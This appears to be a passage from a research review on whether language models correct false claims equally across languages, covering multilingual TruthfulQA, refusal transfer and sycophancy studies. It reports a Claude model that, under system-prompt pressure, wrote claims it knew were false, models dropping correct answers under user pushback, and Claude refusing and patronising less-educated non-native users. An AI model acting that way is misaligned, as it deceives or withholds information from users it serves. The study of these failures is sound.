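The most direct evidence comes from the multilingual version of TruthfulQA, because Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of answers the judge accepted as truthful rose from 48.0% to 79.1% in English, but only from 47.0% to 49.8% in Basque. The table shows the score before post-training and the gain in percentage points for all six pairs of models.

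| Model | English, before | English, gain | Basque, before | Basque, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.7 | 28.3 | 41.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 | 36.9 | 40.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.2 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 30.1 | 38.6 | 2.0 |

Averaged over the four Llama models, the gap between English and Basque grew from 1 point to 26. With 817 questions, a change of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, so three of the four models may not have improved in Basque. Human readers saw the same pattern when they marked 100 of Llama 3 70B's answers in each language. They judged 36% of its English answers truthful before post-training and 67% afterwards, while the Basque figure fell from 54% to 48%.

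The similar starting scores slightly overstate the evidence that the Llama models learned to be truthful in English and not in Basque. A pretrained model may repeat a myth in English because the myth is common online, even though its training data also included the correct explanation many times. Post-training can then teach it to give the explanation instead. In Basque, the same model may be unable to recall a correct explanation, or may misunderstand the question, so the same training would help less.

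Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that several of the pretrained models had trouble understanding Basque questions. The models can't have misunderstood every question, because every pretrained model gave the popular wrong answer about cutting an earthworm in half. Still, poor comprehension could explain much of the missing gain.

The two Gemma models gained about 30 points in Basque, so post-training can make a model more truthful in a low-resource language. The comparison doesn't show why Gemma did so much better than Llama. Google may have used more Basque examples, or Gemma may have already understood Basque better.

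### Why are Spanish, Catalan and Galician harder to compare?

Llama 3.1 70B's score rose by only 3.7 points in Spanish, 2.2 in Catalan and 5.5 in Galician. These results are less similar to the Basque result than they appear, because frequent "I have no comment" answers had raised the pretrained model's scores in these three languages. The model may have picked up the phrase from the worked examples in the prompt, one of which used it to answer a question about the square root of a banana.

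In Spanish, the pretrained model scored 62.5%, but 22.5% of its answers were uninformative. If the judge accepted all of those as truthful, only 40.0% of the answers were both truthful and informative. After post-training, the score was 66.2%, and nearly all the answers were probably informative. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative could therefore have risen by as much as 26 points. The table applies the same calculation to both 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

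| Language | Estimated gain, Llama 3 70B | Estimated gain, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 32 |
| Spanish | 38 | 26 |
| Catalan | 36 | 22 |
| Galician | 30 | 21 |
| Basque | 9 | 5 |

These are upper estimates, because they assume that the post-trained models always gave informative answers. Human readers judged 91–97% of Llama 3 70B's post-trained answers informative, depending on the language, so the true gains may be several points smaller. The multiple-choice scores follow the same pattern more weakly, with Llama 3 70B gaining 14 points in English, 7 to 9 in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and 1 in Basque.

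The results for Llama 3 70B suggest that English post-training can transfer well. Meta intended that model for use in English, yet it seems to have improved about as much in Spanish and Catalan as in English. Llama 3.1's list of post-training languages omitted Catalan, Galician and Basque, but the gains in Catalan and Galician were about four times as large as in Basque. The model probably understood those two languages much better because they are closely related to Spanish and Portuguese, while Basque has no known relatives.

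Adding Spanish examples doesn't seem to have helped either. Spanish was one of Llama 3.1's post-training languages, but the 70B model scored 66.2% in Spanish, compared with 71.7% for Llama 3 70B. This is a poor test of whether correction examples would help, since most of Meta's multilingual examples were about other things. But it does suggest that a developer's list of languages is a weak guide to how truthful the model will be in each one.

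### Does safety behaviour carry over between languages?

Researchers have studied whether safety training carries over between languages much more for harmful requests than for false claims. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that studies have repeatedly found weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. But there is evidence that models don't learn to refuse separately in each language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that when a model refuses, its internal activity follows much the same pattern across the languages where its safety training works.

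Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text, and transfer there was limited. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Patterns from languages where safety training worked fully or partly carried over broadly, while those from languages where it had largely failed had no reliable effect in any language. Similar internal patterns didn't always lead to similar behaviour.

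This may help explain why, according to Yong and colleagues, refusal training transfers poorly while training a model to avoid toxic language transfers well. A model could represent refusal the same way in English and Tajik but fail to recognise a Tajik request as one it should refuse.

If the shortage of examples in other languages were the main problem, adding them should help. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* with preference training, in which a model learns from ranked pairs of replies. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that covers 23 languages and had not yet received this kind of training. They trained one version on 50,000 English prompts and another on the same number divided equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo compared each version's replies with those of the original model.

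In languages that weren't in the training data, the English-only version won 46.3% of the comparisons and the five-language version won up to 54.9%. A win rate below 50% can still be an improvement because the judge could declare a tie. English training therefore helped in other languages, but training in several languages helped more. Scoring fresh replies as the model learned, instead of using a fixed set, raised the win rate in these languages by up to 8 points.

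However, the judge assessed general quality, so the gains may have had little to do with truthfulness. Each non-English training pair contrasted a reply one model had written directly in the language with a reply translated from English. The translation ranked lower 91% of the time, so the model may mostly have learned to write more naturally.

In an older experiment, *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated English safety data into other languages and trained a model on it. The training reduced harmful replies in high-resource languages but made little or no difference in low-resource ones, where it would matter most. This fits the rival explanation, that a model has to understand a language fairly well before post-training in it can help. However, poor translations could have produced the same result, and current models read low-resource languages much better.

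### Is correcting a false claim like refusing a harmful request?

A model can often identify a harmful request from its subject, and the same short refusal works for many different requests. Correcting a claim, however, requires knowledge that this particular claim is false and, ideally, of what is true instead. The tendency to disagree may carry over from English, but it helps little in Basque if the model can't distinguish false claims from true ones in that language. Strengthening the tendency could even do harm, because the model would also dispute more true claims.

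Post-training is not a good way to supply the missing facts. Meta said that Llama 3's post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early multilingual safety study, found some transfer from English safety training to other languages. ChatGPT had the most trouble with prompts that looked harmless but required common sense to see that someone could get hurt. Correcting health myths often requires this kind of knowledge, so transfer may be worse for corrections than studies of refusals suggest.

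*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most multilingual safety tests check only whether a model refuses, so they miss cases where it agrees with a user's dangerous premise. A model that refuses to write a threatening letter in Hindi might still agree with a Hindi-speaking parent who assumes that antibiotics will cure a child's flu.

Even a very capable model can know that a famous claim is false and still repeat it. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When a system prompt steered it that way, the model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it considered them fairly harmless. Anthropic doesn't report this result by language. The experiment in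 *Pushback in a Haystack* also suggests that correcting false claims takes more than knowledge, since the phrase "Wait a minute" made models disagree more often without giving them any new facts.

Training centred on English could therefore explain some of the softer corrections in Hindi and Yoruba. It explains the Chinese results less convincingly. Both Qwen models in that study refuted errors less explicitly in Chinese than in English, although their developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to strengthen safety training across languages, treats Chinese and English as the two dominant languages of an earlier Qwen model. A focus on English also would not explain why chatbots failed less often in French than in English in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, if that difference was real.

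As models improve, it should become easier to tell whether they leave a false claim uncorrected because they lack the knowledge or because of habits learned in post-training. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page compares scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba is 98.5% of its English score, and Claude Haiku 5.5's is 87.0%. The models were tested at the setting that allows the most reasoning, so everyday replies may differ more between languages. If Fable 5.2 still corrected Yoruba speakers much less often than English speakers on the same subjects, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation and post-training a more likely one. For Haiku 5.5, either could be the cause.

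## Do models defer to local claims and local framing?

Changing the language of a question can change which side a model takes in a political dispute. There is much less evidence that models go along with a debunked claim because the user seems to come from a place where people believe it. Models also make many mistakes about particular countries, often when nothing in the prompt suggests where the user lives, so deference to the user's culture can't explain those mistakes.

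### Local claims and local users

A claim is local if people know it mainly in one country or language, such as a regional rumour, a folk remedy or a myth about national history. In South Korea, for example, many people have heard that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill you. A user appears local when the prompt contains cues such as its language, a stated country or an appeal to custom. A prompt can have either feature without the other.

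| | No sign of where the user lives | User appears to be Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Claim known worldwide | Do antibiotics cure flu? | I live in Seoul. Do antibiotics cure flu? |
| Local claim | Can an electric fan kill you in your sleep? | I live in Seoul. Can an electric fan kill you in your sleep? |

If a model tells every user that sleeping with a fan on can be deadly, it has probably never learned the truth or has relied on bad sources. If it corrects the myth for an anonymous user but hedges when the user mentions Seoul, deference is a better explanation. Asking in Korean mixes the two explanations, because the language makes the user seem Korean and also affects what the model can recall and what a web search finds. A clean test would keep the language the same and change only the stated country.

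The claims in such a test should also be false everywhere. The recommended age for a vaccine, for example, varies between countries, so a model may be right to change its answer for a user in Seoul.

### False premises about particular countries

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on 700 English questions with false premises, 100 for each of seven countries. Each question takes at least two steps to check. One question was which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Checking it means identifying those Games as Rio 2016, then establishing that no Iranian won that event. The options were three real wrestlers and "I do not know", which counted as correct.

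| Country | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Pro | GPT-4o | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49% | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| France | 45% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Germany | 47% | 31% | 30% | 23% |
| Iran | 47% | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Italy | 52% | 31% | 24% | 23% |
| UK | 47% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| US | 37% | 18% | 15% | 17% |

Models did as well on questions about Iran as on questions about France, and worst on questions about the United States, although American subjects dominate much of the web. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that the US questions were harder. Another Claude model drafted the questions from Wikipedia pages, and it may have had enough information about the US to write harder ones. The table is therefore a poor measure of how models' knowledge varies by country.

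A model that chooses "I do not know" hasn't always spotted the false premise. When Shafiei and colleagues asked models why they had chosen that answer, Claude scored only 23% for saying that the question contained false information. That is probably a share of its "I do not know" answers, in which case Claude recognised the false premise in about 11% of all questions.

The false premises are also invented. Few Iranians are likely to believe that a fellow Iranian won that medal, so the questions test knowledge of obscure facts more than resistance to local myths.

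### Local myths about history

Official distortions of history are closer to falsehoods that people actually believe. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) pairs a mainstream account with a documented revisionist one for each of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Soviet officials, for instance, hid or played down the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, in which a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. Five models wrote about each event in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage or a social media post, and three LLM judges decided whether each reply was closer to the mainstream account.

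With neutral prompts, between 11% and 32% of replies failed this test, depending on the model. The rate was about 11% for events in Germany and 12% for Russia, but over 35% for Guinea. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a lack of English-language documentation may be one reason, which would make ignorance a more likely cause than deference. (Iran had the highest rate, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event.)

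The scores can't always distinguish ignorance from revisionism. When prompted for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, which the prompt didn't name, one model described a dam failure that never happened. It missed the real disaster but didn't repeat the official denial.

Models rarely presented the revisionist account as true, doing so in at most 4.2% of the replies that failed. More often, these replies left out or softened the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid.

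When prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist version, 81–97% of replies failed. This mainly shows that models will write one-sided text on request, such as a post defending a country against accusations. Someone who asks for such a post may know it is false, so the result doesn't show how models respond to a user who sincerely believes the myth.

### Claims collected in their original language

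A test translated from English will miss most myths that are known only in another language. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to misleading posts on X. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to extract 15,992 claims about politics and finance, in five languages, from 2025 notes that raters had found helpful. About 38% of the claims are false. Models had to label each claim true or false, and the scores below, out of 100, weight true and false claims equally.

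| Model, political claims | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 82.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, with search | 81.2 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 76.2 |
| Grok 4.3, with search | 86.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

Without search, Gemini scored lowest in English. With search, all three models scored 3 to 8 points higher in English than in Spanish, French or Portuguese. Searching may help less in those languages because there are fewer reliable pages about local claims. The same may be true of the claims about Taiwan. But Japanese doesn't fit this pattern, and the Spanish claims may have been harder, because each language was tested on different claims.

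*COMMUNITYFACT* is closer to a native test than TruthfulQA, but it doesn't isolate local myths, because a Spanish post may repeat an American rumour. Some of its labels also concern contested matters, such as the status of Kashmir. Members of the team who independently judged a sample of claims agreed with the labels 90.3% of the time. The test includes no low-resource language. Because it asks models to label claims true or false, it also doesn't measure whether they defer to a mistaken user.

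Such tests are harder to build in languages with fewer resources. In *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026) created a Bangla dataset by translating English material about mental health misinformation in videos. Native-speaking experts checked the translation, and a health expert labelled the claims. Farid and colleagues want future tests to include culturally specific misconceptions and idioms, but a translated dataset is unlikely to contain many. They tested small models, and Phi-4 was the best at picking out health claims. This could help a moderator, but it is different from telling a user that a claim is false.

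VeritasQA includes a Catalan reply that cats have seven lives, the kind of error a native test would be designed to catch. One reply from a small model can't show how common such errors are.

### Does language change which side a model takes?

The clearest evidence that models adapt their position to the language of a prompt comes from political disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, January 2026) reported the positions of nine models on 24 issues. The researchers tried to shift each stance by adding an opposing argument, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, or translating it into a language spoken in the countries concerned. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

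Seven of the issues involved countries with different languages, and seven of the models could answer the translated questions. The stance reversed between the two languages in 18 of the 49 model-issue pairs (36.7%). For example, GPT-4o mini's answer on the Aegean islands favored Greece when the question was in Greek and Turkey when it was in Turkish.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The team used a setting that makes answers more varied, and every model changed its stance on at least one issue when the English question was reworded. Taking the majority answer from three wordings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Asking the same question repeatedly in one language would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

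On some issues, the language of the question made no difference. All seven models gave answers that favored Ukraine over the war that began in 2022, whether the question was in English, Ukrainian or Russian. Perhaps models' answers follow the local view mainly when other sources are divided. If so, they should follow it less often on debunked claims than on territorial disputes, because the evidence against a debunked claim is consistent.

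Territorial disputes differ from debunked claims because who should own an island depends on how people interpret treaties and weigh history, and no single piece of evidence can refute either side's conclusion. Alali and colleagues note that there is no straightforward way to fact-check normative claims. GPT-4o mini's answers were inconsistent and may have misled both groups of users about how settled the question is, but neither repeated a claim that public evidence had shown to be false.

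Debunked claims can still arise within such a dispute. If someone invented a treaty giving the islands to Turkey, a model should reject it as firmly in Turkish as in Greek. A model that changes sides on the dispute between languages might still reject the treaty in both, so its political stance is weak evidence of how often it corrects debunked claims.

### Do models agree with users more in some languages?

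Most multilingual studies of sycophancy also use opinions. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* covers six open models and 38 languages, with translated opinions on 33 topics. For each opinion, the researchers compared two prewritten replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which one the model assigned the higher probability per token. The table shows how often the agreeing reply was more probable.

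| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model favoured agreement more often in the last group, which includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese, but this also brought every model closer to the 50% that random choice would give. A model that barely understood Lao could produce this pattern by guessing, without deferring. Guessing can't easily explain why some models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics, but those models may have favoured the agreeing replies because they were worded more naturally.

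The pattern also seems to depend more on training than on culture. Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, showed no increase in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, but a very large increase in the last group. The researchers acknowledge that translated opinions don't capture culture-specific forms of sycophancy.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) found large differences in agreement between languages with plenty of text. They told three older models that a friend held an opinion about climate change, abortion, feminism or atheism, then asked for the model's own stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the 353 opinions in Arabic, 18% in English and 10% in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 35% in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese, a gap that is hard to explain by culture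 or the amount of text.

A model can agree with an opinion without deferring to the user. If a model expresses more conservative views in Arabic, it will agree with more conservative opinions in that language even if it isn't sycophantic. Presenting each opinion and its opposite would help show whether a model is deferring, since a sycophantic model should tend to agree with both.

Pokharel and Agrawal came closer to testing debunked claims with their TruthfulQA questions. After the model answered, the user objected in one of four ways, such as by saying that most people disagreed or that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered. The table shows how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

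| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen deferred most in English, where its original answers were most accurate, and least in Japanese, where they were least accurate. Models therefore don't always defer more outside English, and high initial accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer. The order of the languages may not be stable, because GPT-5.4 mini deferred most often in Japanese on exam questions.

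Pokharel and Agrawal also count cases where the model changed a first answer that was wrong. They call this "uninformed deference", but reconsidering may have been sensible, since the user was objecting to a wrong answer. None of the four objections mentioned a country or a culture, so the experiment tested social pressure rather than local framing.

### What happens when only the user's country changes?

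The most direct test of local framing kept the language fixed. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions in English from TruthfulQA and a science test, with a short biography of the user before each question. For highly educated users, they adapted real biographies of PhD students to represent men and women from the US, Iran and China.

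GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed almost no significant differences between countries. Claude Opus did significantly worse for Iranian users on both tests, but it did better for Chinese users than when it saw no biography. A general tendency to indulge foreign users would not produce that pattern. Claude's lower science scores for Iranian users also suggest that it gave them worse answers in general, and didn't just go along with myths.

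Education made a larger difference than country. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. In one refusal, it described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude withheld information from these users that it gave to others, which is harmful but different from telling users that a myth is true.

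Developers have long since replaced all three models, and the biographies differed in more than nationality. The scores also don't show whether Claude's wrong answers matched beliefs that are common in Iran. There is no direct evidence for current models, for users who write in other languages, or for myths that people in the stated country believe. Local framing is therefore a plausible cause of the language gap on debunked claims, but it has little direct support.

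### When should a correction adapt to the user's culture?

A correction that suits the reader's culture may be more likely to work. Farid and colleagues warn that people can reject accurate advice and turn to unreliable sources if the advice is too inappropriate or confusing in their culture. They add that some migrants and refugees distrust official health bodies, so a model may do better to cite a local doctors' group than a government website. Tone can matter too. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, only softened disagreement reliably persuaded Chinese readers, although that result needs to be replicated.

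A model can adapt its tone, examples and sources without changing its verdict. In these invented replies, someone in Seoul has asked how long before falling asleep they need to turn off the fan to avoid suffocating.

| Reply | Effect |
|---|---|
| Many people in Korea grew up hearing this, but a fan can't suffocate you, even with the windows closed. | Adapts the wording and corrects the claim |
| Many people in Korea set a timer, so you may feel more comfortable doing that. | Adapts the wording and leaves the claim standing |
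| Korean families usually turn it off before going to bed, which is the safest choice. | Repeats the claim |

A locally adapted reply fails to correct a claim when the reader can no longer tell that the claim is false. This failure is easy to overlook in the timer reply because everything in that reply could be true. The softened histories that Ortu and colleagues describe have the same problem, such as a reply that calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict".

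Claims about folk remedies need more care to correct because they are often partly right. For example, a good reply can recommend a herbal tea that may soothe a sore throat while rejecting the claim that it cures flu. Dismissing the remedy entirely would be less accurate and less polite.

Some researchers measure how well models reflect local attitudes, which is a different goal from correcting false claims. *Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) compared four models' answers to 42 survey questions with those of people in many countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people's attitudes better when asked in English and DeepSeek-V3 when asked in Chinese, while GPT-5 and Qwen 3 were more consistent. If such a survey included a common health myth, a model could raise its score by endorsing it. A model should accurately describe what people in Korea believe about fans if a user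 asks about that, but it should correct the myth if the user asks whether fans are dangerous.

Adapting to a culture also requires guessing who the user is. A question in Korean may come from a grandmother in Busan, a doctor, or a student in Toronto who has never heard of the fan myth. A wrong guess can make the model sound patronising, as Claude did with the supposed villager. It is safer to adapt to what users have said about themselves and give everyone the same facts.
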